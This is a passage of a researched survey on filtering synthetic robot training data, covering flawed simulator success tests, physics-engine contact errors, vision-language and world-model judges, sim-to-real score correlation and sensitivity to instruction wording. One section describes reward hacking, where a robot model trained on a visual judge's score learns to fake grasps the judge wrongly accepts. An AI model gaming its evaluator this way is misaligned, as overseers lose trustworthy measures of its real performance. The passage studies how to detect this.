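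In one task the robot has to put an object on a stand. The test checks only that the object is horizontally close to the stand and that the program has sent the command to open the gripper, so it accepts a computer mouse still in the robot's grip, 21 centimetres up. In a task to shake a bottle, the test accepts a bottle that the robot has lifted by 3 centimetres but not shaken. Another test counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside it. A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling, because the episode ends as soon as the conditions hold. There is also a test that wrongly rejects a stapler correctly placed on its mat because it is turned by 5 degrees, although the instruction includes nothing about its angle.

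Benchmark designers usually try their tests on scripted demonstrations, which do the task properly and never reach these states, though half-trained robots and programs written by a language model do. When Song and colleagues repaired the tests and scored the same runs again, the verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a model's runs. In a bell-ringing task, one model's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, because its gripper usually stopped above the bell without touching it.

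The damage to a training set depends on how good the generator is. Let s be its true success rate and a the share of failed runs that the test accepts. If the test rejects no good runs, the share of bad examples among those it keeps is

a(1 − s) / (s + a(1 − s)).

With a at 5%, this share is about 0.6% when the generator succeeds 90% of the time, 7% when it succeeds 40% of the time, and 49% when it succeeds 5% of the time. So a slightly loose test does far more harm on the hardest tasks than on easy ones. The pattern is similar in the RoboTwin audit, where false passes made up 3.3% of the successes of a model that scored 93%, and 10.2% for one that scored 46%. Song and colleagues audited the tests as a way of grading models, so the effect on a trained student is unknown. But false passes tend to repeat the same mistake, and models learn repeated mistakes most readily.

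Their repairs also make sense for a training filter. The new tests measure the force between the fingers and the object instead of reading the gripper command. They require only what the instruction requires, and the conditions must hold for a full second. *DenseReward* (2026) adds checks during the task, requiring the object to rise above the table after a grasp and to be close to the target container at the end. It also produces failures on purpose and tests them, because a spoiled grasp may still pick up the object. Liu and colleagues treated the simulator's results as provisional and corrected them using automated checks and people who looked at images.

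### Wrong physics

Even a perfect test in simulation only shows whether a command works in the simulator. For example, a 0.35-kilogram mug weighs about 3.4 newtons. If a gripper's two fingers each press on it with 5 newtons, friction can support up to 2 × 5 × μ newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ = 0.5, friction can support 5 newtons and the mug stays put. If the real mug is smoother, with μ = 0.3, friction can support only 3 newtons and the mug slips. A grasp tested in simulation with μ = 0.5 would therefore pass but fail on the real mug.

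A simulator can compute contact wrongly even with the right parameter values. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that correctly put a can into a basket and let go. Within one simulation step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly computed that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about 2 centimetres, and pushed the two apart at once. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a fixed threshold in the engine's collision code. With a smaller threshold, the same model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on five container tasks, up from 89. Its success rate on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

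Such errors remove good training examples. RoboTwin's scripted demonstration of this task failed in 22 starting scenes. The can shot away in 16 of them, and in 13 the same recorded motions succeeded once Zhou and colleagues limited how fast the engine separates overlapping objects. They also tested setting the can down in the basket at 300 positions close to the one in the failed episode. The can flew out in 91% of cases in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo, another engine.

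The opposite error can make a bad grasp look good. In another benchmark that uses PhysX, Zhou and colleagues found objects hanging from a gripper that was fully open. A simple rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. They inspected 20 of those and confirmed that the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it in 10.

### Tasks that nobody managed to solve

One successful run proves that a task is feasible, but repeated failures don't prove that it is infeasible. This matters even more when a language model writes the tasks as well as the commands.

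In *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra build kitchen tasks such as putting a cup in the sink. The model chose from the objects, layouts and task types that the simulator supports, and revised its choice when a check failed. It made 20,323 attempts and saved 16,450 tasks, but only 62% of the attempts passed the physical checks, so at least 3,700 of the saved tasks did not pass.

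A second agent, also running on GPT-6 Astra, attempted a selection of the tasks and completed about 38%. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures by apparent cause. Agent errors, such as a poor choice of grasp, accounted for 38% of all attempted tasks, and software problems for 12%. The remaining 12% had suspected faults in the task itself, such as an object too large for the gripper. Some tasks in this last group may still be feasible, since a robot can sometimes lift a wide pot by its handle. Keeping only completed tasks would have discarded about four tasks that failed for other reasons, and may be feasible, for every one with a suspected fault.

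A separate inspection of 400 tasks was less conclusive. It found an uninterrupted successful run for 34 of the 151 single-skill tasks and one of the 249 tasks that combine several skills. The rest were unresolved, many because the checking software could not yet handle the goal.

The usual remedy is to try again with more information. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) gives a language model exact object positions and has it revise failed attempts, for example by changing the angle of approach or the depth of contact, then keeps only the successful runs. These revisions produce successful runs for more of the feasible tasks.

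### Demonstrations from a planner

A planner can also produce the motion, while the language model only states the goal. In *DREAM* (2026), by Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, a user films the robot's workspace for about a minute and types a request such as "put the fruits on the plate". GPT-4o-mini turns this into On(banana, plate) and On(peach, plate), using relations the developers defined beforehand. A planner then searches for an order of actions, and for grasps, positions and paths that avoid collisions. The system runs each plan in simulation and keeps those that pass a series of tests. It generates up to 1,000 runs from 50 successful ones by moving the objects and adapting the motions, and it renders camera images from a 3D reconstruction of the workspace.

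A misread request can produce wrong demonstrations if the resulting goal is valid. If the model returned only On(banana, plate), for example, every demonstration would pass with the peach still on the table. Sato and colleagues argue that a misread request leads to missing demonstrations, not wrong ones, because the software rejects any goal it can't parse, but this is true only of malformed goals. The simulator also includes only the robot, the movable objects and the surface under them. The rest of the room is a picture, so an arm could swing through a lamp without penalty.

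The process discards many attempts. The planner succeeded every time with one block and one bowl, but only 62% of the time with two pieces of fruit. About a third of the adapted motions passed the tests. The tests also reject runs in which the arm bumps the target before grasping it or drags it across the table.

Sato and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language-action models on the results and compared them on a real arm with the same models trained on 100 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot.

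| Task and model | 100 human demonstrations | 1,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Block into bowl, π0.5 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Block into bowl, SmolVLA | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Two fruits on plate, π0.5 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Two fruits on plate, SmolVLA | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Each of the three improvements amounts to a single trial, so the results show rough equality at best. Each generated demonstration is also less useful than a human one, partly because it contains needless wrist rotations. Generated demonstrations do save time when many are needed. The system takes 36 or 95 minutes, depending on the task, to produce its first demonstration, and then a few seconds for each one. It becomes faster than a person after 73 demonstrations of the block task or 168 of the fruit task. Almost all of the system's time is spent on computation rather than human work.

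### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

Several groups have run the same robot models in simulation and in reality and compared the success rates. They usually report Pearson's r, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. A simulator that halved every score would still get r = 1. The groups often also report the mean maximum rank violation, which measures wrong rankings. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains it as the largest real difference in score between a model and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, averaged over all the models. If three models really score 70%, 60% and 20%, and the simulator swaps the best two, the result is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 7 points.

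Correlations between simulated and real success are mostly high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, with 752 real trials, and less certain results for opening and closing things. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four models on three tasks. In Sato and colleagues' reconstructed workspace, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99 and the simulated ranking matched the real one, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. But each of these two correlations comes from only three models, and with so few, unrelated scores would reach 0.98 about one time in sixteen.

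A few extreme points can also raise r. *Tacinf* (2026), which simulates touch sensors, reports an r of 0.998 for eight models, two of which never succeeded. Without those two, r is 0.961.

Precise tasks carry over less well. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation but 0.74 when it includes all its tasks. One model put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts and never in simulation. Soft objects are difficult too. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which covers tasks such as packing a toy and routing a rope, the simulator usually tracked whether a model was getting better or worse during training, but its success rates sometimes differed from the real ones. The paper attributes this to differences in appearance and motion and to small numbers of trials.

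This evidence supports using a simulator to choose between models. Filtering training data is more demanding, because a particular motion that works in simulation must also work on the robot. Success rates in simulation and on the robot can match even when different attempts fail. In *X2Real*, a model that put a spoon in a bowl succeeded in 80% of simulated attempts and all the real ones, but the real robot picked the objects up smoothly on the first try, while the simulated one succeeded in a different way.

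### Robots trained only in simulation

A more direct test is to train a model entirely on simulated motions and run it on a real robot. *SimVLA* (2026) did this with a vision-language-action model for a mobile robot, using 35 tasks in computer-generated kitchens. The model worked in real rooms it had never seen, and it outperformed π0.5 even though π0.5 had trained on 50 real demonstrations in the test room.

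*Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports a more modest result. Its model, which predicts future camera images along with the robot's motions, trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and succeeded in 35% of real attempts on average. That was better than a different type of model trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations. Because the models differ in type, the comparison can't show how many simulated demonstrations are needed to match one real demonstration. Simulated motions can evidently teach a robot to grasp real objects, but in this case not reliably.

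## Filtering with model judges and predicted outcomes

Some tasks don't suit a physics simulator because they involve things that are hard to model, such as water and towels, or because nobody has modelled the building where the robot will work. Developers can use trained models to judge the commands instead. A language model can check the commands against the instruction, and a vision-language model can check a picture or video of the result. If no robot has carried out the commands, a world model, a network trained to predict what happens next, can generate a predicted result to check.

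### How a model reaches a verdict, and what fools it

A text judge is a language model that receives the request and the program, usually with the list of skills, and answers yes or no. ROBO-INSTRUCT uses one to choose between an original and a rewritten instruction, and SymPlan uses one to check specifications taken from video. A text judge can detect faults that a symbolic simulator has no rule for. It would probably reject `pick("table")`, since ordinary text contains plenty about the size of tables. But it doesn't run the program or track the gripper's state, so it may miss the error in the toy-collecting program, where every line looks sensible and the error appears only in a later room. The judge may also make the same errors as the generator, especially if both are the same model. For example, a model that usually leaves out the check for a towel may accept a program that omits it.

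A vision-language model can judge the result without object positions or a separate test for each goal. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL a video and a task and asked whether the robot had followed the instruction, allowing only 0 or 1 as an answer. But an image can hide details that determine whether the robot succeeded, since fingers that close 2 centimetres in front of a mug look much like fingers that hold it.

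A world model can predict the wrong outcome. *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows an attempt with the gripper in the wrong place. The attempt failed in a physics simulator but succeeded in the predicted video, so even a perfect judge of that video would have accepted it.

### What a judge's errors do to a training set

Suppose a share f of the generated pairs is faulty. A judge accepts a share a of the faulty pairs and rejects a share r of the good ones. Among the pairs it keeps, the faulty share is

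af / (af + (1 − r)(1 − f)).

The table shows what happens to 100 pairs when a and r are both 10%.

| Faulty pairs before | Faulty pairs kept | Good pairs kept | Good pairs discarded | Faulty share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 0.8% |
| 51 | 5.1 | 44.1 | 4.9 | 10.4% |
| 90 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 50% |

ROBO-INSTRUCT's generator, which was wrong about 51% of the time, is in the middle row, where the judge helps a lot. With a generator that is wrong only 7% of the time, roughly like SymPlan's, the same judge discards 9.3 good pairs to remove 6.3 faulty ones. That can still be worthwhile, because a generator can easily replace the discarded pairs. It is not worthwhile if the judge mostly rejects long or unusual programs, since the trained model would then see few of them.

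Adding a second judge whose errors were unrelated to the first one's would reduce the faulty share in the middle row from 10.4% to 1.3%. Running the same model again may barely lower that share, because it is likely to accept the same 5.1 faulty pairs.

Retries make it more likely that the judge will wrongly accept a program, as they do with a symbolic simulator. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of accepting each program for an impossible instruction, it has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of accepting at least one of four attempts and a 69% chance of accepting at least one of eleven.

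### The trade-off in *No Free Checker*

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 checkers for robot behaviour, grouped them by who or what supplies the verdict, and compared their availability and credibility. Availability covers the resources a verdict requires, how early it arrives and how often one can get it. Credibility is how strongly a high score indicates that the robot did the task.

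| Source of the verdict | Example | Availability | What limits credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | someone watches the run | costly and sparse | people can be subjective or inconsistent |
| A written rule | a simulator's test of the end state | cheap once the state is known | the rule or the state estimate may be wrong |
| A trained model | a vision-language model scores a video | cheap, and possible for every frame | the model may do badly on unfamiliar material |
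| The robot's own model | its uncertainty about the next action | almost free | a familiar-looking failure can score well |

Wan and colleagues find that credibility falls as availability rises, which gives the survey its title. They base this on comparing families, since the two properties have no common numerical scale. Written rules fit the pattern least well, since an engine like SymPlan's is both fast and fairly credible on preconditions. Most of the work is in writing the rules and describing the scene before the engine can make its first check.

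The survey also identifies three methods in the literature for testing whether a checker works. The most common is to compare its verdicts with people's. A single agreement rate omits details such as how many verdicts were compared and whether the errors were false acceptances or false rejections. The type of error matters for training data because a false acceptance adds a failure, while a false rejection discards a good example. In one benchmark in the survey, leading general models made both errors on tasks whose outcomes people judge easily. For example, they classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Agreement also depends on the material being judged. One checker's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded video and video from a world model.

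A model judge can rank video models well and still be a poor filter. Jang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL's verdicts with people's on simulated kitchen videos from four video models. People accepted 81%, 79%, 92% and 94% of the videos, and Qwen2.5-VL accepted 8%, 10%, 19% and 29%. The correlation between these rates is 0.92, so the judge is useful for ranking the video models, but as a filter it would discard at least two thirds of the best model's good videos. GPT-4o made the opposite error on videos of unfamiliar behaviours, accepting 38% of one video model's output where people accepted 15%. At least 61% of the videos it accepted were therefore bad by people's standards.

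Another method is to train a robot model on the checked data and measure whether it improves. This tests what developers want from a filter, but each test requires a training run, and Wan and colleagues found few such tests.

### Searching for a judge's mistakes

The remaining method is to test a checker on behaviour selected or trained to score well on it, as in reinforcement learning when the checker's score is the reward. For example, a visual judge might mistake a gripper closed in front of a mug for a grasp. That mistake may be rare in ordinary data, but a model trained on the judge's score can learn to close its gripper in front of mugs. This is usually called reward hacking.

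Filtering a fixed set of pairs involves no such search, so Wan and colleagues consider a low average error good enough for it. Rejection sampling with retries is in between. The generator doesn't learn from the verdicts, but each retry is another chance to hit one of the judge's mistakes, as in the calculation for impossible instructions.

The survey proposes scoring the model before and after training, using both the training judge and a panel of judges not used in training. Suppose the training judge's success score rises from 50% to 80% and the panel's from 48% to 54%. The panel's scores then support 6 points of the 30-point gain, or a fifth. Researchers have measured this kind of divergence for language models. The survey, whose search ended in July 2026, found no shared benchmark for robots that tests how easily a model can exploit different learned checkers.

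### A visual judge after every subtask

Liu, Wang and Ye (2026) used a visual judge in *V-CAGE* to catch what they call silent failures, in which the code runs without an error but an object slips from the gripper or the robot misses a switch by millimetres.

V-CAGE starts from a broad request such as "get ready for work", which a language model splits into subtasks for the robot's skills. The software then places objects in a simulated scene one at a time, marking the space each one occupies as prohibited so that later objects can't overlap with it. The robot attempts the subtasks in the simulator. After each attempt, Gemini 3 receives an image and a description of the subtask, and the run ends if the model rejects the attempt.

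Judging every step is strict. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of successful subtasks, a flawless run of five subtasks survives with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. A run with one failed subtask gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%, if the judge accepts 10% of failures. Long tasks therefore become scarcer in the training set even when the robot does them correctly. (These error rates are only an illustration, since the paper doesn't report Gemini 3's.)

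Robot models trained on V-CAGE's data succeeded in 64.6% of attempts on average over 35 tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark, compared with 46.9% for models trained on data from a simpler version. The simpler version accepted any run that finished without an execution error. The paper credits the judge with much of the improvement, but the simpler version also lacked the map of prohibited space, so this comparison can't separate the judge's effect from that of better scenes.

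V-CAGE uses a physics simulator, so it could have tested each end state from exact positions. With a visual judge, people don't have to write a test for every new subtask. Song and colleagues found 61 defects in hand-written tests, so it isn't obvious whether such tests or the visual judge would make more mistakes.

### Predicting the result of a plan

In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) tested a world model as a checker on a small robot arm that sorts and stacks coloured blocks. They used it to choose a plan before the arm moved, but the same procedure could filter training pairs.

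GPT-4o first proposes three plans made of skills such as "put the red block to the left of the blue block". For each step, the world model predicts how the scene will change. It predicts the numbers a vision network uses to describe each patch of the image, which is much faster than generating the image itself. A smaller network, the critic, then checks whether successive predicted states fit together and estimates the probability that the last one meets the goal. If no plan passes, GPT-4o revises its proposals up to twice. If none passes after that, the robot carries out the best plan anyway.

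Each method in the table had 60 episodes and used the same planner and skills. RLA-WM is an earlier world model of the same general type, and the pixel-based model predicts images.

| | GPT-4o alone | Pixel-based world model | RLA-WM | Verify2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 53.3% | 46.7% | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct plans | 93.3% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Plans verified | no critic | no critic | 61.8% | 100% |
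| Seconds per planning call | 3.4 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 24.0 |

Verify2Act succeeded in 18 more episodes than GPT-4o alone, but better plans can explain at most four of them. GPT-4o alone planned correctly in 56 of 60 episodes, and a difference between 56 and 60 would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Most of the gain came from fewer slips in grasping and placing, even though both systems used the same skills. Slips caused failure in 17% of Verify2Act's episodes and about 40% of GPT-4o's, a gap too large to attribute to chance. (The published percentages for GPT-4o add up to 103%, so one of them must be slightly off.) Perhaps the critic tends to choose plans that are easier to carry out, but the paper doesn't test this.

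With RLA-WM, the critic could not verify 38% of the plans that the robot carried out. These succeeded 67% of the time, and the verified ones 59%, so the verdict did not help predict success. This is partly because most failures were slips, which checking a plan can't predict. But only 5% of the plans were wrong, so the critic must have failed to verify at least a third of the correct ones. As a data filter, it would have discarded those correct plans.

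Eze and Crick also ran a test that leaves out slips. For 42 real scenes, they worked out in simulation which plans were correct, then had each world model and its critic rank the plans. Verify2Act put a correct plan first in 97.6% of scenes and RLA-WM in 71.4%. For these figures, software had first redrawn the camera images in the style of the simulated training images. On the original camera images, Verify2Act fell to 71.4% and RLA-WM to 23.8%. Guessing would score about 6%. So a learned predictor doesn't remove the need for a simulator here, because the training data came from a simulated copy of the workspace and the best results needed that copy again.

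A 24-second wait is long for someone who has asked a robot to move a block, but it is tolerable for a training set, since 5,000 such calls would take about 33 hours.

### Training data from predicted video

A world model can also produce training examples. DreamGen takes a video model trained on internet video and fine-tunes it on recordings of one robot. Given an instruction and a photograph of a scene, the model then generates a video of that robot following the instruction.

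A video contains no motor commands, so a separate network has to infer them. An inverse dynamics model takes two frames and predicts the actions that lead from one to the other. It learns from real recordings with known actions, then labels the generated video with actions frame by frame. The alternative, a latent action model, compresses the visible change between two frames into a short code. It needs no recorded actions, but a motor cannot execute the code. Jang and colleagues therefore used inverse dynamics for most of their experiments.

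They added the generated examples to a small number of real demonstrations, mostly 10 to 13 per task.

| Robot | Tasks | Real demonstrations only | With generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100 arm | 2 | 21% | 45.5% |

The tasks included folding towels and wiping up liquid, which are hard to simulate. Real data was still better when there was enough of it. The humanoid reached 69% with 100 real demonstrations per task and no generated video.

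More surprisingly, generated videos helped with behaviours that were missing from the robot's recordings. A humanoid model trained only on picking and placing scored 11.2% on 14 new behaviours, such as pouring and ironing. After training on 50 generated videos for each, it scored 43.2%. The scores include partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle without pouring. Generating the data takes a lot of computing. One set of 240,000 examples took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 processor-minutes per example.

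### Removing impossible motion

A generated example can be wrong because the video shows something impossible or because the inferred actions don't match the video. A judge that sees only the video can't detect a mismatch.

*RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) checks the actions by replaying them on a simulated robot. A small classifier compares the robot's movement in the replay with its movement in the generated video, and rejects the example if the two differ. The researchers trained the classifier on real recordings paired with their replays, and created mismatched pairs by shifting one video in time or swapping it for a video of another attempt.

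RoboCurate reports a hand check of 400 generated examples, 27 of which had a good video but wrong actions. The replay check rejected 19 of the 27, and a vision-language judge rejected one. On 24 simulated humanoid tasks, a model trained with unfiltered examples succeeded 22.7% of the time. Filtering with either of two video judges barely changed this, giving 22.8% and 23.0%, while RoboCurate's full filter, which also includes a video judge, gave 29.3%. Each rate comes from 1,200 trials, so the full filter's gain is unlikely to be noise from the trials. When the model had 1,000 demonstrations per task for its final training instead of 300, filtering raised success only from 34.0% to 34.6%.

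Replaying only the robot's movement doesn't test what happens to the objects, so the arm's motion can match the generated video perfectly even if a cup in the video jumps into the hand. Jiang and colleagues rebuild the objects in a physics simulator from photographs, replay the inferred actions, and keep an example only if the robot completes the task. This catches impossible arm positions, as well as contacts that look real in a flat image but would miss because the hand is at the wrong depth.

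They also varied the share of failed examples in the training data, which the experiments on mislabelled and toppled-cup demonstrations did not do. The table gives the average success rate over seven tasks on a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task.

| Share of examples that passed the replay | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42.9% | 55.0% |
| 80% | 32.9% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 24.3% |

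When one example in five was a failure, success fell by 10 to 13 points. If the total number of examples stayed the same, the mixed sets also had fewer good ones, which would explain part of the drop. The result still suggests that the 10% of faulty pairs the judge left in the earlier calculation could matter for models that output motions.

Video judges are improving. *RoboProbe* (2026) reports that vision-language models have trouble detecting physical violations directly, so it first gives them evidence from object tracking and 3D geometry. Separate measures then cover faults such as objects that vanish or pass through one another. *WorldPhy* (2026) trained a judge on more than 12,000 human scores, and its scores match human scores more closely than those of the judges it was compared with. The same paper tested 13 world models and found persistent errors in how contact causes movement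 and how objects support each other, both of which a robot needs to learn for grasping and stacking.

Some researchers try to repair the motion instead of discarding it. *CASTER* (2026) extracts the task-relevant features of a flawed video, then computes a feasible motion with those features in a simulated copy of the scene. *EVA* (2026) trains the video model with a reward that measures the arm's motion, based on the inferred actions. In human ratings, the arm's motion became 20.9% more plausible, contact with objects improved only modestly, and instruction following stayed about the same.

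In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) had an existing robot model, π0.5, act inside a video model that takes the robot's actions as input. The robot model chooses an action, the video model predicts the next second of camera images, and the robot model responds to them. The actions are already known, so they don't have to be inferred. To get more varied attempts, the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the arm's starting position.

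People picked out 25 to 50 successful attempts from the 400 generated for each task. If 40 of the 400 were good, an automatic judge that misjudged 10% of the good attempts and 10% of the bad ones would keep 36 of each. Fine-tuning π0.5 on the attempts that people chose raised its success rate from 38.7% to 83.4% on real tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions. That comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the selection.

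The robot mainly improves at identifying which object to move and where. The video model predicts collisions and sliding objects imprecisely, and it underestimates how often the robot succeeds. Guo and colleagues don't expect the model to be accurate enough to improve the robot's physical skill on familiar instructions.

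## Testing the trained model for distribution shift

A developer who has filtered 5,000 pairs can set a few hundred aside and test the trained model on them. The score will usually be high, but it mostly measures how well the model handles requests that came from the same generator and passed the same checker as the training data. A real user might instead hint at a task, as in "the bathrooms are out of towels again", and the building might have a room that the synthetic data never included, such as a sauna.

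The requests a deployed model receives can differ from its training pairs in at least four ways. Each difference needs its own test, because a single overall score doesn't identify which one lowered it. BLAZER, for example, performed worse on a real arm, but several things had changed at once.

| Difference | Example for the towel robot | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|---|
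| People's wording | "The bathrooms are out of towels again" | the request | the task, the building and the test of success |
| New objects and places | bathrobes for the sauna | the names or the scene | the sentence pattern and the number of steps |
| Longer tasks | towels, then soap, on three floors | the number of steps | the skills and the kinds of object |
| The model's own mistakes | the gripper still holds a towel from the last room | the state in which the model takes over | the request |

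Requests that no program can fulfil need a further test set of their own.

### The same task in template and human language

*From Templates to Natural Language* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) provides the clearest test of a shift in wording. The models are given a description of an arrangement of washers, screws, nuts and bridges on an 8-by-8 grid and write Python code to build it. Shapes can be stacked, and a bridge covers two cells and needs support under both ends. A simulator runs the code, which succeeds only if every shape, colour, position and stacking order matches the target.

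Each target has two instructions, one from a template and one written by a person. A template instruction might be "Place a blue washer in the 2nd row, 2nd column". For the same washer, a person wrote "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge". Simple boards contain one object made of several shapes, and the model has to write a function that builds it. Regular boards repeat an object in a pattern. For these boards, the prompt supplies the function, and the model only has to call it in the right places, usually with loops.

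Kranti and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on 2,240 boards with template instructions and no human ones, then tested them on 130 boards of each type. They did not fine-tune GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Simple, template | Simple, human | Repeated, template | Repeated, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98% | 40% | 100% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 8% | 75% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 9% | 65% | 12% |
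| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98% | 68% | 100% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 53% | 100% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 68% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 72% | 64% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 88% | 98% | 60% |
| A person | not tested | 98% | not tested | 76% |

The two Qwen2.5-Coder models have identical scores on template instructions, but on human instructions the larger one scores 28 points higher on simple boards and 19 points higher on repeated ones. A developer who tested only on templates would have had no reason to choose the larger model.

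Training on templates still helped a lot. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B followed human instructions successfully on 14% of simple boards and 23% of repeated ones. Kranti and colleagues found that most models needed at least 1,000 training examples to handle human wording reliably.

The human instructions are also inherently harder. One person who had not written them spent about 30 hours rebuilding all 260 boards from them and got 76% of the repeated boards right. Some instructions are wrong. In one published example, the target has a green screw but the instruction asks for a blue one, so a program that follows it fails. The best trained model's 54% on repeated boards is therefore better compared with 76% than with 100%.

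The errors fall into two groups. In placement errors, the simulator refuses a command, for example because a bridge has no support or a shape lies off the board. In mismatches, the code runs but builds the wrong thing. After training, mismatches made up 72% to 84% of the errors on repeated boards for five of the six models. On simple boards, placement errors were still half or more of the total for five of the six, so models trained only on correct code kept writing infeasible commands. (For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on simple boards, the paper gives the share of placement errors as 64% in one place and 41.5% in another.)

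An earlier preprint by Kranti and colleagues has rather different results. They trained seven models, with one pass through the data instead of three. With human instructions, Llama-3.3-70B reached 78% on simple boards but only 15% on repeated ones. They also tested the models on household tidying, where a model turns a rule such as "clothes go in the laundry basket" into pick-and-place commands. With familiar objects, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 60% to 0% after fine-tuning, while the 32B version rose from 86% to 94%.

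In the published version, the 7B model scores 0% on tidying both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can't explain a change in the untrained model's score, so the fall must depend partly on how the researchers ran the test. The 32B model also improves on tidying, from 82% to 90%, but with 96 scenarios that gain could be due to chance.

### Rewording instructions for vision-language-action models

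Models that output motions have the same weakness. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, reworded the instructions for ten simulated tasks in 4,092 ways. All ten tasks start from the same scene, so the robot can tell which one to do only from the instruction. The success rates of seven model configurations fell by between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fell least, from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter fell most, from 98.2% to 46.3%.

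Replacing an object's name with a synonym, such as "range" for "stove", lowered success the most, by 20 to 51 percentage points. Indirect requests also lowered it. Success averaged about 83% when the wording of the action stayed the same and about 48% when the instruction was a question or a hint such as "The stove is still off". In 80% to 96% of failures, the arm's path was further from the successful paths than any of those were from each other, which suggests that the models were mostly attempting the wrong motion rather than carrying out the right one badly.

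Other studies seem to contradict this, but that may be because the models they tested ignore the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that models are largely insensitive to rewording, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that their actions stayed the same even when the instruction was garbled text. In many LIBERO tasks, a model can identify the task from the scene alone, as it could in the experiment with mislabelled demonstrations.

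A rewording test needs a control in which the instruction names a different task. If the robot still does the original task, its good score on paraphrases isn't evidence that it understands them. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran this control on a modified π0.5. Its success rate fell from 75.6% with paraphrases to 2.9% with the wrong instruction, so that model does use its instructions.

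Most paraphrase sets come from a language model and reflect its typical phrasing. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) instead collected 392 phrases from people. In 37 survey submissions, respondents aged 11 to 85 watched a video of each finished task and wrote how they would request it from an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. Respondents never saw the benchmark's own instruction, and the researchers kept respondents' typing errors. A version of π0 succeeded with 23.0% of these phrases on 12 simulated tasks, compared with 36.1% for the benchmark's wording, though the second figure comes from only one phrase per task.

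Watts and Cui also searched for single edits with large effects. In one extreme case from this search, π0.5 succeeded at a simulated task every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Among the pairs of phrases they tried for tasks in the model's fine-tuning data, 44% showed a statistically significant gap of at least 18 points in success rate. For tasks outside that data, 5% did, which is about what chance alone would produce at their threshold.

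### What reduces the sensitivity to wording

The usual remedy is to add paraphrases to the training data. Watts and Cui estimate that this training improved the π0 model's success rate on natural requests by 20% in relative terms, but changing one detail of the wording could still change the success rate by up to 61 points. They also describe a study by Kirouane and colleagues in which training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved sensitivity to wording. Adding more tasks does not replace adding more phrasings. When Kim and colleagues compared two versions of one model, the version trained on four times as many tasks lost 32.4 points under paraphrasing, while the other lost 33.2.

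Another option is to rewrite each request before the robot model receives it. Watts and Cui scored thousands of phrasings, either in simulated runs or by comparing the robot model's predicted gripper actions with recorded demonstrations. They then had a language model summarise the results as 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". A second model applies the rules once to each new request, which adds about 4 seconds before the robot moves with the locally run model they tested.

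Yin and Zhang changed the architecture without training on paraphrases. They had noticed that models often represented the right task internally but still produced the wrong motion. In VLA-Adapter, success rose from 60% to 96% when they replaced the internal features of a paraphrase with those of the original wording just before the last stage. Their redesigned models process the instruction separately from the camera image before combining the two.

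| Remedy | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by rules | π0, people's phrases | 23.0% | about 28% |
| Rewriting by rules | π0.5, LIBERO tasks from its fine-tuning data | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| Separate text processing | SmolVLA, LIBERO-Para | 4.5% | 49.1% |
| Separate text processing | VLA-Adapter, LIBERO-Para | 46.8% | 70.9% |
| Separate text processing | π0.5, LIBERO-Para | 73.6% | 75.6% |

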